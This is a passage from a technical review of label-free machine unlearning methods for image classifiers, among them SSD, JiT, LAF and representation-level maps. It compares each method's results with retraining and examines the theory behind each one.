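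The face experiments used about 17,500 photographs of 105 celebrities and removed one person at a time. Averaged over five people, forget accuracy was 0% with both methods. Retain accuracy was 98.4% with SSD and 98.2% with LFSSD, compared with 98.5% for the original model and 100% for the retrained one. LFSSD therefore did almost as well as SSD here without using labels.

Both methods did much worse on subclasses. The table shows forget accuracy for five subclasses of CIFAR-20 with ResNet-18.

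| Subclass | Retrained | SSD | LFSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby | 80.0% | 8.9% | 0.8% |
| Lamp | 23.0% | 0.0% | 7.3% |
| Mushroom | 10.5% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Rocket | 10.7% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Sea | 91.5% | 75.4% | 18.1% |

Every figure is below the retrained model's. SSD and LFSSD cannot account for the rest of the superclass because they do not estimate how a retrained model would classify the forget set.

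When the task was to forget 100 random CIFAR-10 images, the original model's accuracy on them (95.3%) was already close to the retrained model's (94.1%), so this measure can't show much forgetting. Accuracy on these images was 93.6% with SSD and 94.9% with LFSSD. Accuracy on the other data fell from 90.7% to 88.7% with SSD and 89.8% with LFSSD. On the vision transformer, the original model's membership inference attack (MIA) score was closer to the retrained model's than either method's. A single image shares most of its important weights with the rest of its class, which may leave few suitable weights to shrink.

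### Later tests of SSD and LFSSD

SSD is still in use. *FiCABU* (2025) builds on it for an unlearning processor in edge devices, which run AI models locally. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses SSD as a baseline for deleting single records, with the same α = 10 and λ = 1. Two other studies tested how reliable the method is.

Lanyon and colleagues trained 75 ResNet-18 models on each dataset, differing only in their random seed, and ran each unlearning method ten times on each model. The original SSD code isn't deterministic, because the batch averages depend on how the data are shuffled. Foster and colleagues had called SSD deterministic and tested it on a single trained model. More importantly, when SSD was used to forget whole classes, its retain accuracy varied between trained models with a standard deviation of about 11 points, so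 a good result on one model is weak evidence of a good result on another. The standard deviation was about 3 points for LFSSD and 0.2 for random relabelling.

They then corrected the code to square each example's gradient separately, but kept the old α. LFSSD became very stable, with a standard deviation in retain accuracy of about 0.25 points. SSD's forget accuracy had hardly varied before, but its standard deviation was now about 21 points. This may be because the corrected ratio can't exceed 20 for a class of CIFAR-20, so only the most specialised weights can pass a threshold of 10, and their number may differ from model to model. Lanyon and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected version needs its own α.

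*UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) studies how to remove a class when the developer has only a few of its images. Its own method also shrinks weights but computes no gradients. On ResNet-18, it feeds the forget images through the network, ranks the 512 channels of the last block by their average activation, and multiplies the incoming and outgoing weights of the top-ranked channels by a factor below 1. It repeats this for up to 20 rounds. The developer fixes the share of channels in advance, so the size of the edit doesn't depend on the number of images.

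The table shows the sum of the absolute differences from the retrained model in retain accuracy and forget accuracy, so lower is better. The first three rows use every training image of the class.

| Setting (ResNet-18) | SSD | LFSSD | UnAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full class | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-20, full class | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100, full class | 0.50 | 0.38 | 1.15 |
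| CIFAR-10, five images | 89.85 | 67.07 | 0.21 |

All three methods come close to retraining when they have the full class. With five images, SSD and LFSSD fail badly on CIFAR-10, and retain accuracy can fall by up to 86 points. Importance scores from five images are noisy, and the ceiling on the ratio rises from 10 to 10,000, so many weights can pass the threshold by chance. Using the retrained model to choose a new α for SSD barely improved its result. On CIFAR-100, however, LFSSD's distance with five images was only 0.44, better than UnAct's 1.37.

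This experiment measures how well a method forgets a whole class when given only a small sample of it, which is different from forgetting just the sample. If someone asked a company to delete five photographs, a model retrained without them would still recognise the class, so UnAct's near-zero accuracy on that class would be extreme over-forgetting.

Muizz and colleagues also removed five classes one after another. By the fifth request on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-20, SSD's accuracy on the removed classes exceeded 50%. Foster and colleagues had expected the stored importances to remain valid over many requests, and predicted that outdated ones would at worst protect some weights unnecessarily. Such protection could cause this incomplete forgetting. On CIFAR-100, however, SSD handled repeated requests better than UnAct.

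Even the close matches with retraining are weak evidence of forgetting. Muizz and colleagues tested setting the forgotten class's logit to zero, which changes none of the features the network uses to recognise the class. This still came within 0.09, 0.25 and 0.33 points of retraining on the three datasets, about as close as any of the methods.

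## Does making a model's output flat around an example make it forget?

SSD and its loss-free version rely on importance scores from an earlier pass over all the training data. JiT (Just in Time), which Foster and colleagues proposed in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning*, needs only the trained model and the unlabelled forget examples. It adds random noise to each forget example and trains the model to give the noisy copies the same output as the clean one. The idea is that if the output barely changes around an example, the model no longer depends on that example.

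### From information gain to a loss

The argument starts from information gain, the amount a model learns from an example. Foster and colleagues imagine a training set of a million black cats and a million white dogs. Removing one cat from the set would hardly change the model, so unlearning that cat should hardly change it either. An example unlike all the others may have moved the decision boundary, so unlearning it should move the boundary back.

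Measuring information gain directly would require the rest of the training data. JiT replaces it with something computable from the model and the example alone, in five steps:

1. An example's information gain indicates how much it influenced the model. Foster and colleagues explicitly postulate this.
2. An example has low information if its neighbourhood, meaning all inputs within some distance r, predicts it. Formally, H(X|Y) ≈ 0, so almost no uncertainty about the example X remains once the neighbourhood Y is known. This is a definition.
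3. The model's output should be nearly constant around a low-information example. They expect this but don't prove it.
4. Flattening the output around a high-information example therefore removes its influence. This is the converse of step 3, and it doesn't follow from it.
5. The change in output divided by the size of the noise measures how flat the output is. This is the only derived step, and it is the usual approximation of a slope by a small difference.

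Step 4 is the weakest, because a model's output can be flat around an example it has memorised. Suppose a developer trains a model on a cat picture mislabelled "truck", together with many noisy copies that have the same label. The model will output "truck" everywhere near the picture, so its output there will be flat, but it will have memorised the picture more firmly than if it had been trained on it once. Foster and colleagues leave a rigorous link between smoothness and forgetting to future work.

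They also develop the argument for a single example and assume that the effects of several examples add up. This assumption can fail. Two nearly identical photographs of the same person are easy to predict from each other, so each has low information, yet deleting both may remove all of the model's information about that person. The same problem affects class forgetting, because each image of a rocket is easy to predict from the other rocket images.

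For a forget example x, the loss is

ℓ = (1/N) Σⱼ ‖f(x) − f(x + ξⱼ)‖ / ‖ξⱼ‖

Here f(x) is the model's output and ξⱼ is the j-th of N noise vectors. JiT draws each component of ξⱼ from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a noise vector of length 2 changes the output by 0.6, its ratio is 0.3. JiT lowers the average ratio by gradient descent in a single pass over the forget set.

The loss uses no labels or retained examples. It also has a trivial minimum, since a model that gives the same output for every image has zero loss.

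### The loss on a classifier with one weight

Foster and colleagues argue that the loss pulls a forget example towards the decision boundary and changes little in flat regions. A classifier with a single weight is simple enough to check this exactly. Let p = sigmoid(wx) be the probability of the correct class, with w and x both positive, so that the boundary lies at zero. As the noise shrinks, the loss approaches the slope of p at x, which is w · p(1 − p). Differentiating this with respect to w gives

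∂/∂w [w · p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p) · [1 − wx · tanh(wx/2)]

The expression in square brackets is zero at wx ≈ 1.54, where the model's confidence is about 82%.

| wx | Confidence p | Derivative of the slope | Effect of reducing the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 | w and confidence fall |
| 2 | 88% | −0.05 | w and confidence rise |
| 3 | 95% | −0.08 | w and confidence rise |
| 5 | 99% | −0.03 | w and confidence rise |

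Gradient descent can reduce the slope at x by lowering w, which flattens the whole curve, or by raising w, which moves the example further into the flat part at the top. Above 82% confidence, it raises w. Networks are usually more confident than that about images they trained on, so in this limit JiT would make the model more certain about most of the examples it is supposed to forget.

The real method uses noise of a finite size, which can reverse this result. If the noise is either +δ or −δ with equal probability, the average loss is

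[sigmoid(w(x + δ)) − sigmoid(w(x − δ))] / 2δ

When δ is larger than x, the noise reaches across the boundary. As w grows, the first term then grows and the second shrinks, so reducing the loss always lowers w. When δ is smaller than x, reducing the loss again raises w above a certain confidence. JiT's noise therefore has to be large enough to change the model's answer, although the loss is motivated by treating the noise as a small step for estimating a slope.

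The calculation also assumes that f gives probabilities. If f gives the logit wx instead, the ratio equals w for every example and every amount of noise. Reducing the ratio then lowers w equally wherever the example lies, so the loss no longer has the selectivity that information gain was meant to provide. A real network has many weights and can change its output around one image without rescaling its output everywhere, so neither calculation predicts what happens in practice.

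Two small experiments by Foster and colleagues supported JiT. The first used points in a plane. When the forget point lay in a region where the output changed quickly, retraining moved the boundary considerably, and JiT produced almost the same boundary as retraining. The second removed one CIFAR-10 class from a two-layer convolutional network. JiT raised the entropy of the model's outputs on that class, and the entropies did not differ significantly from the retrained model's. Retain accuracy fell from 99% to 97%. But failing to detect a difference doesn't establish that the entropies are equal, and two models can be equally uncertain while favouring different classes.

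### JiT compared with Boundary Shrink

Boundary Shrink is a useful comparison because it also trains only on the forget set. It uses a similar but wrong class as the pseudo-label, and it needs the true label to find that class. The table shows results for class forgetting, where a retrained model has 0% accuracy on the forget set. The face results are averages over five people.

| Forgotten class and network | Forget accuracy, JiT | Forget accuracy, Boundary Shrink | Retain accuracy, JiT | Retain accuracy, Boundary Shrink |
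|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 rocket, ViT | 51.9% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-100 mushroom, ViT | 77.9% | 0.0% | 87.7% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100 lamp, ViT | 93.9% | 2.0% | 88.4% | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-100 baby, ViT | 38.7% | 0.0% | 87.2% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-100 baby, VGG11 | 11.1% | 16.9% | 67.1% | 66.9% |
| ImageNet | 10% | 60% | 83.6% | 85.9% |
| Celebrity faces, VGG11 | 11.6% | 83.6% | 91.8% | 93.9% |

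On the vision transformer, pseudo-labels worked much better. The original model recognised 97.2% of the lamps, so JiT hardly affected that class. Boundary Shrink reduced accuracy on rockets and mushrooms to 0% without any extra loss of retain accuracy.

The order reverses on ImageNet and the faces, where JiT forgot much more than Boundary Shrink but also damaged the retained classes more. On the faces, Boundary Shrink made membership easier to detect, raising the average MIA score from 23.4% for the original model to 58.8%. The score was 5.9% after JiT and 3.3% after retraining. *Representation Unlearning* (2026) also lists Boundary Shrink among the methods that fail to forget a class when they have no retained data.

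JiT is clearly better than two earlier methods that also work without retained data, GKT and EMMN. GKT trains a new network on generated images while blocking information about the forgotten class. On the CIFAR-100 task with the vision transformer, its retain accuracy was 1.0%, which is chance level. After EMMN, which trains on optimised noise, retain accuracy was 84.7%, but the model still classified 91.6% of the forgotten images correctly. With JiT, retain accuracy averaged 86.9% over the same five classes, and accuracy on the forgotten images averaged 57.3%.

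For subclasses of CIFAR-20, the vision transformer made the opposite error:

| Subclass | Forget accuracy, retrained | Forget accuracy, JiT | Forget accuracy, Boundary Shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby | 93.2% | 0.0% | 93.3% |
| Lamp | 34.5% | 0.0% | 89.6% |
| Mushroom | 26.6% | 0.0% | 88.4% |
| Rocket | 22.3% | 0.0% | 48.4% |
| Sea | 95.1% | 0.0% | 78.9% |

A retrained model classifies most babies as people because it was trained on other people, but after JiT the model misclassified every baby. This conflicts with the information argument, which implies that examples that are easy to infer from the remaining data should change least. JiT also lowered retain accuracy from 95.7% to 87.4% in the baby and sea experiments. Foster and colleagues regard over-forgetting as the easier error to correct, because a developer can choose milder settings. But choosing them correctly requires an estimate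 of the retrained model's accuracy, which can't be obtained from the forget set alone.

On VGG11, JiT's average forget accuracy over the five subclasses was 40.6%, close to the retrained model's 38.3%, partly because errors on different subclasses cancelled out. After JiT, accuracy was too low on babies (49.8%, against 67.7% for the retrained model) and too high on mushrooms (33.7% against 8.8%).

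When the task was to forget 100 random CIFAR-10 images, JiT changed the model only slightly:

| Network | Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | MIA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Original | 100.0% | 98.9% | 90.8% |
| ViT | Retrained | 98.8% | 98.6% | 91.8% |
| ViT | JiT | 98.0% | 98.0% | 78.8% |
| VGG11 | Original | 92.0% | 87.0% | 70.1% |
| VGG11 | Retrained | 91.0% | 87.7% | 78.9% |
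| VGG11 | JiT | 88.7% | 86.3% | 64.2% |

JiT avoids the large overshoot of random relabelling, which cut VGG11's forget accuracy to 51.3%. But the original model was closer than the JiT model to the retrained one on every measure in the table except the vision transformer's forget accuracy. These results show that JiT does limited harm here, but they are not evidence that it removes the influence of individual images.

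JiT is fast. It removed rockets from the vision transformer in 629 seconds, compared with 1,397 for Boundary Shrink and 1,940 for retraining. These times include about 470 seconds for loading and evaluating the model. Without that, JiT took roughly 160 seconds and Boundary Shrink roughly 930, although times varied by over 100 seconds between runs. On VGG11, both methods added only a few seconds.

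### Sensitivity to settings and batch normalisation

A developer has to choose the learning rate and the size of the noise, σ. Foster and colleagues searched for these with 250 trial runs per task. For the vision transformer, they settled on a learning rate of 1.5 with σ = 0.8 for classes, 0.5 with σ = 1.5 for subclasses, and 0.01 with σ = 0.5 for random images.

Small changes in the learning rate made little difference, but changes by a factor of ten or more had large effects. On VGG11, more noise generally meant less forgetting and higher retain accuracy. This is because the network was already so sensitive that noise of any size changed its output, and the loss divides that change by the size of the noise. For networks that tolerate noise better, an intermediate amount often worked best. Averaging over a larger number of noisy copies makes the result more stable but takes longer.

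These searches weaken the claim that JiT needs only the forget set. A developer with no other data could run the same 250 trials but couldn't measure how much each one damaged the model. The developer could instead reuse settings from a similar task, which worked reasonably well when Foster and colleagues applied their VGG11 settings for CIFAR-100 classes to the faces.

JiT also has a problem with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values using their average and spread over the current batch. This makes an image's output depend partly on the other images in the batch, but JiT's loss treats each image separately. Foster and colleagues recommend removing these layers, choosing a different network, or switching to layer normalisation, which uses only the image itself. This is a serious restriction because many unlearning experiments use ResNet-18, which has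 batch normalisation throughout.

*Supplementary Materials for CLUE* (2026), which accompanies a paper on unlearning for mobile devices, independently tests JiT under the name Lipschitz Unlearning. The table gives accuracy on test images of the retained classes after removing one class.

| Network and dataset | Retrained | Boundary Shrink | JiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 97.2% | 91.2% | 11.1% |
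| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 86.6% | 61.6% | 1.0% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 89.5% | 83.4% | 11.1% |

These scores are 1/9 and 1/99, exactly what a model would get by giving every image the same retained label. Such a model may well have reached the trivial minimum of JiT's loss, where the output is the same for every image. *Supplementary Materials for CLUE* suggests batch normalisation as one possible cause. That could apply to the ResNet but not to the vision transformer, which uses layer normalisation.

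The settings may also have contributed to the complete collapse. The test tuned the learning rate and number of iterations on one class and then applied the best combination to the others, but it did not tune the noise in the same way. Its highest learning rate was 0.001, far below the values that Foster and colleagues used for the vision transformer, but it allowed up to 20 iterations. The collapse shows that settings tuned on one class can fail on another and that nothing in the loss stops the damage, though it is not evidence that JiT always destroys a model.

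### When the forget set is not enough

Better settings cannot solve every problem of working without retained data. In the threshold learner example, different training sets can produce the same model, but retraining after the same deletion can produce different models. Radić and colleagues prove that when this happens, no useful forget-only procedure can match retraining in every case. To match it, the model would have to store more about its training data.

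The median works the same way. The datasets {−10, −10, 0, 0, 0, 0} and {0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 10} both have a median of 0. Deleting three zeros from each changes the medians to −10 and 10. A forget-only procedure receives the same input in both cases, a median of 0 and three zeros to delete, and that input isn't enough to determine the new median.

Adding random noise to the answer doesn't solve this. Radić and colleagues require the distribution of unlearned models to lie within distance ε of the distribution obtained by retraining and then running the unlearning procedure with nothing to delete. They also require the procedure to return a model close to the one it was given when there is nothing to delete, because otherwise it could pass by always returning the same useless model.

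In the strictest version of their definition, ε limits the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probabilities after retraining and after unlearning. Suppose the noise moves a retrained median by 10 or more with probability 0.001. The forget-only procedure has the same output distribution for both datasets, so for at least one of them, its output has a probability of at least 0.5 of being at zero or on the wrong side of it. After retraining on that dataset, the probability is at most 0.001. The ratio is at least 500, so ε is at least log 500, or about 6.2. Less noise makes the ratio larger.

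If N datasets share a model and their retrained models lie far apart, a single distribution has to cover N separate regions. The strict version of the theorem then gives

ε ≥ log N + log(1 − u)

where u is the probability that the output for a retrained model lands outside its own region.

Such collisions exist for any procedure that minimises the number of training errors over a set of possible classifiers, provided that at most τ examples are enough to single out each classifier. But the general construction fills the forget set with repeated examples that outweigh the rest. With τ = 3, it has 12 forget examples and at most three retained ones, which is an unusual deletion request. For the support vector machine, deleting a single example is enough to produce a collision.

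The theorem does not rule out success when the model holds enough information to determine the result of retraining. Radić and colleagues class JiT as a forget-only method and suggest that such methods succeed in practice when the request is benign, the model is stable, other data stand in for the retained data, or the definition of unlearning is weaker. Forgetting 100 random images from the vision transformer looks like a benign request, because retraining changed accuracy on them by only 1.2 points. It is an open question whether a method could use what large networks memorise to guarantee unlearning.

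JiT uses the model's sensitivity around each forget example, which isn't always enough to match retraining. Radić and colleagues also study ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large coefficients, on data where each example belongs to one category and has the label +1 or −1. With a penalty of 1, a category's coefficient is the sum of its labels divided by one more than the number of examples in it. Two examples with opposite labels give a coefficient of 0, and so do four examples with two of each label. After one positive example is deleted, retraining gives −1/2 in the first case and −1/4 in the second. If every category is balanced, the original model outputs zero everywhere, so JiT's loss is already zero and it would leave the model unchanged in both cases.

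## Can forgetting be done on internal representations without labels?

JiT trains on a model's output. Label-Agnostic Forgetting (LAF) works one step earlier, on the representation, which is the list of numbers a network computes from an image just before it scores the classes. Shen and colleagues split the network into an extractor, which produces the representation, and a classifier, which turns it into logits. In their ResNet-18 the representation has 256 numbers. LAF changes only the extractor:

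1. Fit a variational autoencoder (VAE) h to the representations of all training images. A VAE is a small network that compresses its input into a few numbers with some random noise, here 16, and then reconstructs the input from them. It reconstructs familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly.
2. Fit a second VAE, h_f, to the representations of the forget set only. Freeze both.
3. Update the extractor so that h still reconstructs the retained representations well, while h_f reconstructs the forget representations badly.
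4. Update the extractor again to bring the retained representations back to where the original extractor put them.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 in every epoch, using as many retained images as forget images.

Step 4 is necessary because the classifier never changes. It learned its decision rules on the original representations, and without labels a developer can't retrain it on new ones. LAF therefore needs the retained images, and it works only if the old classifier still works on the new extractor's representations.

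The first VAE, h, should describe the retained data, but Shen and colleagues fit it to all the data so that a developer can train it before any request arrives. Training it takes nearly half of LAF's runtime. Fitting h to all the data did no harm when they removed a class from CIFAR-10, where retain accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 76.8% when h was fitted to the retained data alone. However, h also learns from the forget images, so a developer who reuses it for the next request keeps some information about those images.

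### The two losses and their signs

Let r(z) = ‖z − h(z)‖² be the error of the first VAE on a representation z, and r_f(z) the error of the second. The extractor loss in step 3 is

L_UE = Σ_retained r / (r + 1) − Σ_forget r_f / (r_f + 1)

Minimising −r_f directly could push the forget representations away without limit and wreck the network. The fraction prevents this because it never exceeds 1. Its slope is 1/(r + 1)², which is 0.25 at an error of 1 and 0.01 at an error of 9. The same cap weakens the protection of retained images, since a retained representation with a large error gets almost no correction.

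The equations that lead to this loss lack a minus sign, so they minimise the log-likelihood of the retained representations, which would make those representations less likely. The final loss uses reconstruction errors instead and has the correct sign.

The alignment loss in step 4 compares each image's new representation with its original one. If s(x) is their cosine similarity, n is the number of retained images and τ is a constant, the loss simplifies to

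L_RA = Σ_retained s(x) − n · log Σ_forget exp(s(x)/τ)

The main text minimises this loss, but an appendix maximises it. Minimising is right if s is a distance, but if s is a similarity, the loss must be maximised, because minimising it would push the retained representations away from their old positions. Slides from a talk by Shen and colleagues show that the retained representations are meant to stay close to the originals while the forget representations move away.

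Under this formula, the average push on a forget image is 1/τ times the push on a retained image when there are equally many of each. τ was 20 for both class and random removal on CIFAR-10, so this loss mostly protects the retained images.

### LAF's results

The table shows what happened when Shen and colleagues removed one class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. LAF+R adds a repair step, one epoch of ordinary training on labelled retained images. Unrolling records the gradients from the first epoch of training and later adds them back to the weights.

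| Method | Retain test accuracy | Forget test accuracy | MIA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 87.0% | 0.0% | 67.8% |
| LAF | 82.4% | 2.2% | 50.5% |
| LAF+R | 87.2% | 0.2% | 58.2% |
| Boundary Unlearning | 83.3% | 1.0% | 61.2% |
| Bad Teacher | 86.5% | 6.2% | 45.0% |
| Unrolling | 84.3% | 0.0% | 67.6% |

LAF removes most of the class without using labels, but Boundary Unlearning and Unrolling come closer to the retrained model on all three measures. LAF's attack score is 17 points below the retrained model's on CIFAR-10 but 26 points above it (52.3% against 26.5%) on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

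The repair step closes the gap in retain accuracy. It also lowers forget accuracy, probably because the repair data contain no images of the forgotten class, so every example pushes that class's logit down. Shen and colleagues do not test the repair step without LAF, so their results don't show how much of LAF+R's success comes from ordinary fine-tuning. They also trained the original ResNet for only 20 epochs, compared with 40 for the retrained one, so some of the gain may come from finishing the original's training.

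For random removal, the forget set was 40% of the images in five of the ten classes.

| Dataset and model | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | MIA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, retrained | 78.1% | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| CIFAR-10, LAF | 73.3% | 82.2% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10, LAF+R | 79.5% | 84.7% | 57.7% |
| SVHN, retrained | 75.2% | 93.4% | 58.8% |
| SVHN, LAF | 76.1% | 92.3% | 57.9% |
| SVHN, LAF+R | 76.1% | 93.6% | 58.0% |

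These are close matches, especially on SVHN, but the comparison leaves out the original model, which may have been just as close. The retrained CIFAR-10 model scored lower on its own training images (84.0%) than on test images, so these networks seem to have memorised little that LAF could remove.

Shen and colleagues report the original model's scores in a test on networks trained for a single epoch. On CIFAR-10, LAF lowered forget accuracy from 46.1% to 44.5% and retain accuracy from 45.6% to 43.6%, so it affected both sets about equally. On SVHN, forget accuracy fell by nine points and retain accuracy didn't fall.

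Label-free unlearning is especially attractive when the labels are wrong. In a third task, Shen and colleagues gave wrong labels to 60% of the images in five classes, trained a model on them, and then used LAF to unlearn the mislabeled images. On SVHN, test accuracy was 89.3% after LAF, compared with 93.4% after retraining. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10, where LAF reached 47.6% and retraining 64.7%.

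### Which loss does the work?

Shen and colleagues also ran LAF with one of its losses switched off. Each cell shows retain accuracy followed by forget accuracy after class removal.

| Dataset | Full LAF | No extractor loss | No alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.0%, 0.3% | 98.9%, 0.4% | 14.0%, 62.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 89.7%, 2.4% | 91.4%, 8.7% | 9.2%, 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.4%, 2.2% | 7.6%, 34.9% | 33.0%, 3.6% |
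| SVHN | 85.8%, 0.3% | 61.1%, 0.2% | 9.5%, 2.2% |

Without alignment, the model collapses on every dataset, which confirms that the old classifier doesn't work on the shifted representations. The extractor loss, which is the reason for training two VAEs, helps less consistently. On MNIST, the alignment loss alone did as well as full LAF because it has its own forgetting term. But it destroyed the model when used alone on CIFAR-10, which is hard to explain because it is supposed to preserve retained representations.

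The results differ for random removal. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy stayed at about 82% without the extractor loss and rose to 84.7% without the alignment loss. On SVHN, test accuracy fell to 40.8% without the alignment loss.

A plot of the FashionMNIST representations gives some evidence that the method achieves its aim. In the retrained model, the forgotten T-shirts moved towards the shirts. After LAF, one group of T-shirts overlapped almost completely with the shirts, and another lay between the shirts and the dresses. The losses don't specifically push T-shirts towards shirts, so the T-shirts probably ended up there because the two classes were already next to each other.

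### An added map and two bounds

*Representation Unlearning* leaves the trained network unchanged and inserts a small map f between the extractor and the classifier. The map replaces each representation z with z′ = f(z). When retained data are available, f is a single linear layer. Training f is fast because no gradient has to pass through the rest of the network.

The method states its two goals in terms of mutual information. With capital letters for the random variables, X_r for retained images and X_f for forget images, they are

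I(Z′; Z | X_r) = 0 and I(Z′; X_f) = 0

The first quantity is zero for every possible map, including one that sends all images to the same point, so it cannot show, as intended, that the map loses nothing about the retained images. It is always zero because an image completely determines its representation Z, so once X_r is given, Z has no uncertainty left for Z′ to reduce.

The loss that the paper derives as an upper bound is still sensible. It treats both the old and the new representation as the centre of a Gaussian with variance 1, for which the KL divergence is half the squared distance:

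L_r = ½ · average of ‖z_r − f(z_r)‖²

Minimising this keeps the retained representations in place, whatever one thinks of the quantity it bounds.

The second goal is meaningful. If Z′ carries no information about which forget image went in, the map has hidden the differences between those images. The bound compares each new forget representation with the representations z of all training images:

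L_f = ½ · average of ‖z − f(z_f)‖²

The average squared distance from a fixed point to a set of points equals the squared distance from that point to the set's mean, plus the set's variance. The variance doesn't depend on f, so minimising L_f moves every forget representation to the mean of all representations. In an ideal network with balanced classes, every class centre is equally far from that mean, and the classifier would give all classes about the same probability. This target is therefore similar to the uniform soft target.

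The full loss is L_r + βL_f with β = 0.001. Such a small weight is enough for class forgetting, because the part of the space where the forgotten class lies contains few retained images to hold the map in place. For random forgetting, retained and forget images lie in the same places. The best the map can do at a shared position z is

f(z) = (z + β·mean) / (1 + β)

With β = 0.001, this moves the representation a thousandth of the way to the mean, so the map should change almost nothing.

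### The zero-shot form and neural collapse

Without retained images, a developer can't compute their representations. The zero-shot form uses the classifier's weights instead, which contain one vector w_c for each class c. It relies on neural collapse, a pattern in which, late in training, the representations of each class cluster tightly around one prototype and these prototypes line up with the classifier's weight vectors. The two losses become

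L_r = ½ Σ_c (N_r,c / N_r) · ‖w_c − f(w_c)‖²

L_f = ½ Σ_c (N_c / N) · ‖w_c − f(z_f)‖², averaged over the forget set

Here N_c is the number of training images in class c, N_r,c is the number that remain after deletion, and N and N_r are the totals.

To compute N_r,c, the developer has to know how many forget examples belong to each class, though not which ones, so this form is not strictly zero-shot. The counts also determine which class prototypes the map preserves. When a whole class is forgotten, its N_r,c is zero and nothing constrains the map to keep that class's prototype fixed. The version with retained data uses no labels.

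The class-forgetting experiments removed one class from CIFAR-10, five from CIFAR-100 and ten from Tiny-ImageNet. Each cell gives test accuracy on the retained classes and then on the forgotten ones.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 94.1%, 0.0% | 74.4%, 1.1% | 59.7%, 0.0% |
| Added map | 93.5%, 1.9% | 73.4%, 0.2% | 58.7%, 0.6% |
| Zero-shot map | 93.2%, 4.0% | 69.3%, 0.2% | 51.6%, 0.5% |
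| Boundary Shrink | 83.7%, 11.8% | 52.5%, 20.7% | 47.9%, 22.0% |

Both maps do very well, and on Tiny-ImageNet the zero-shot map took 1/757 of the retraining time. The zero-shot map loses more retain accuracy on datasets where the networks are further from neural collapse. A rule that assigns each representation to the nearest class centre agreed with the classifier on 99.96% of images in CIFAR-10, 99.1% in CIFAR-100 and 93.6% in Tiny-ImageNet. Adding strong noise to the CIFAR-10 prototypes cut retain accuracy from 93.2% to 71.5%, while accuracy on the forgotten class stayed near zero, so a developer who checks only forget accuracy would not notice bad prototypes.

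Forgetting a random 10% of the data gave the results the formula predicts on two of the three datasets. The table gives the accuracy of a membership inference attack.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.0% | 70.5% | 79.2% |
| Retrained | 54.2% | 68.7% | 73.0% |
| Fine-tuned on retained data | 54.4% | 64.1% | 71.3% |
| Added map | 57.7% | 70.9% | 75.6% |
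| Zero-shot map | 55.2% | 70.3% | 74.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the first map closes only 0.3 points of the 3.8-point gap between the original and retrained models, and on CIFAR-100 it moves slightly away from the retrained model, although *Representation Unlearning* describes its scores as tightly mirroring retraining. Plain fine-tuning matches retraining better on CIFAR-10. The zero-shot map comes closer to retraining than the first map, perhaps because it holds only the prototypes in place and is freer to move individual images, including retained ones.

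Because the extractor keeps its original weights, it still holds everything it learned from the forget set. Anyone with a copy of the model can delete the map and recover the original. The paper acknowledges this and limits its claim to users who can only query the model.

### Removing only what the forget set adds

Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, argue that unlearning should remove only marginal information, meaning what the forget set adds beyond the retain set. JiT's argument starts from a similar idea, but Xu and Strohmer turn it into a test that an outside auditor could run.

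The auditor flips a fair coin Z. On heads, the auditor draws an example from the retain set, and on tails from the full training set, which includes the forget examples in their true proportion α. An observer sees only the model's output S and guesses how the coin landed. The model satisfies ε-marginal unlearning if no set of outputs changes the odds of tails to heads by more than a factor of e^ε in either direction.

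To train for this, they minimise

(1 − λ) · (loss on retained data) + λ · I(S; Z)

The first term is ordinary training on labeled retained examples, and the second needs no labels, so the method is label-free only for the forget set.

The appeal of this definition is that it doesn't mention a retrained model. A regulator could check it from the data and the model's outputs, without repeating the training or trusting the developer's logs. Xu and Strohmer also prove that a low mutual information gives a guarantee. If I(S; Z) is at most μ, then an output that breaks the limit on the odds appears with probability at most

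√(2μ) / tanh(ε/2)

For μ = 0.0001 and ε = 0.5, this is 5.8%, so in at least 94.2% of audits the output would change the odds by a factor of at most 1.65.

But the guarantee is weak for small forget sets. Suppose the forget set is 1% of the data and the model gives every forget example an output that it never gives a retained one, which fully exposes the forget examples. The auditor draws a forget example in only 0.5% of audits. Every other output changes the odds by only 1%, so the model passes with ε of about 0.01 and an exception rate of 0.5% without having forgotten anything. This model would fail the strict definition, which allows no exceptions. But at ε = 0.1, even the strict definition allows an output to be 11.5 times as common on the forget set as on the retain set.

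Another theorem connects the definition to retraining. It bounds the distance between the unlearned and retrained models' output distributions on the full training data by the sum of three terms. The first depends on how well both models predict the retained labels, the second on I(S; Z), and the third on how differently the retrained model behaves on the retain set and the full set. If each model's average KL divergence from the true label distribution is 0.01, the first term alone is 0.14. But changing every output on a 1% forget set can move the overall distribution by at most 0.01, so the bound is too loose to show whether the model has forgotten such a set.

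Xu and Strohmer also argue that a well-behaved retrained model should meet their condition, because any model that violates it must react sharply to some changes in its input. But their lower bound on this sharpness contains the factor ρ^(m+1), where ρ is a small radius and m is the number of outputs. With ρ = 0.1 and ten outputs, that factor is 10⁻¹¹, so quite smooth networks can probably violate the condition.

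### Tests of marginal unlearning

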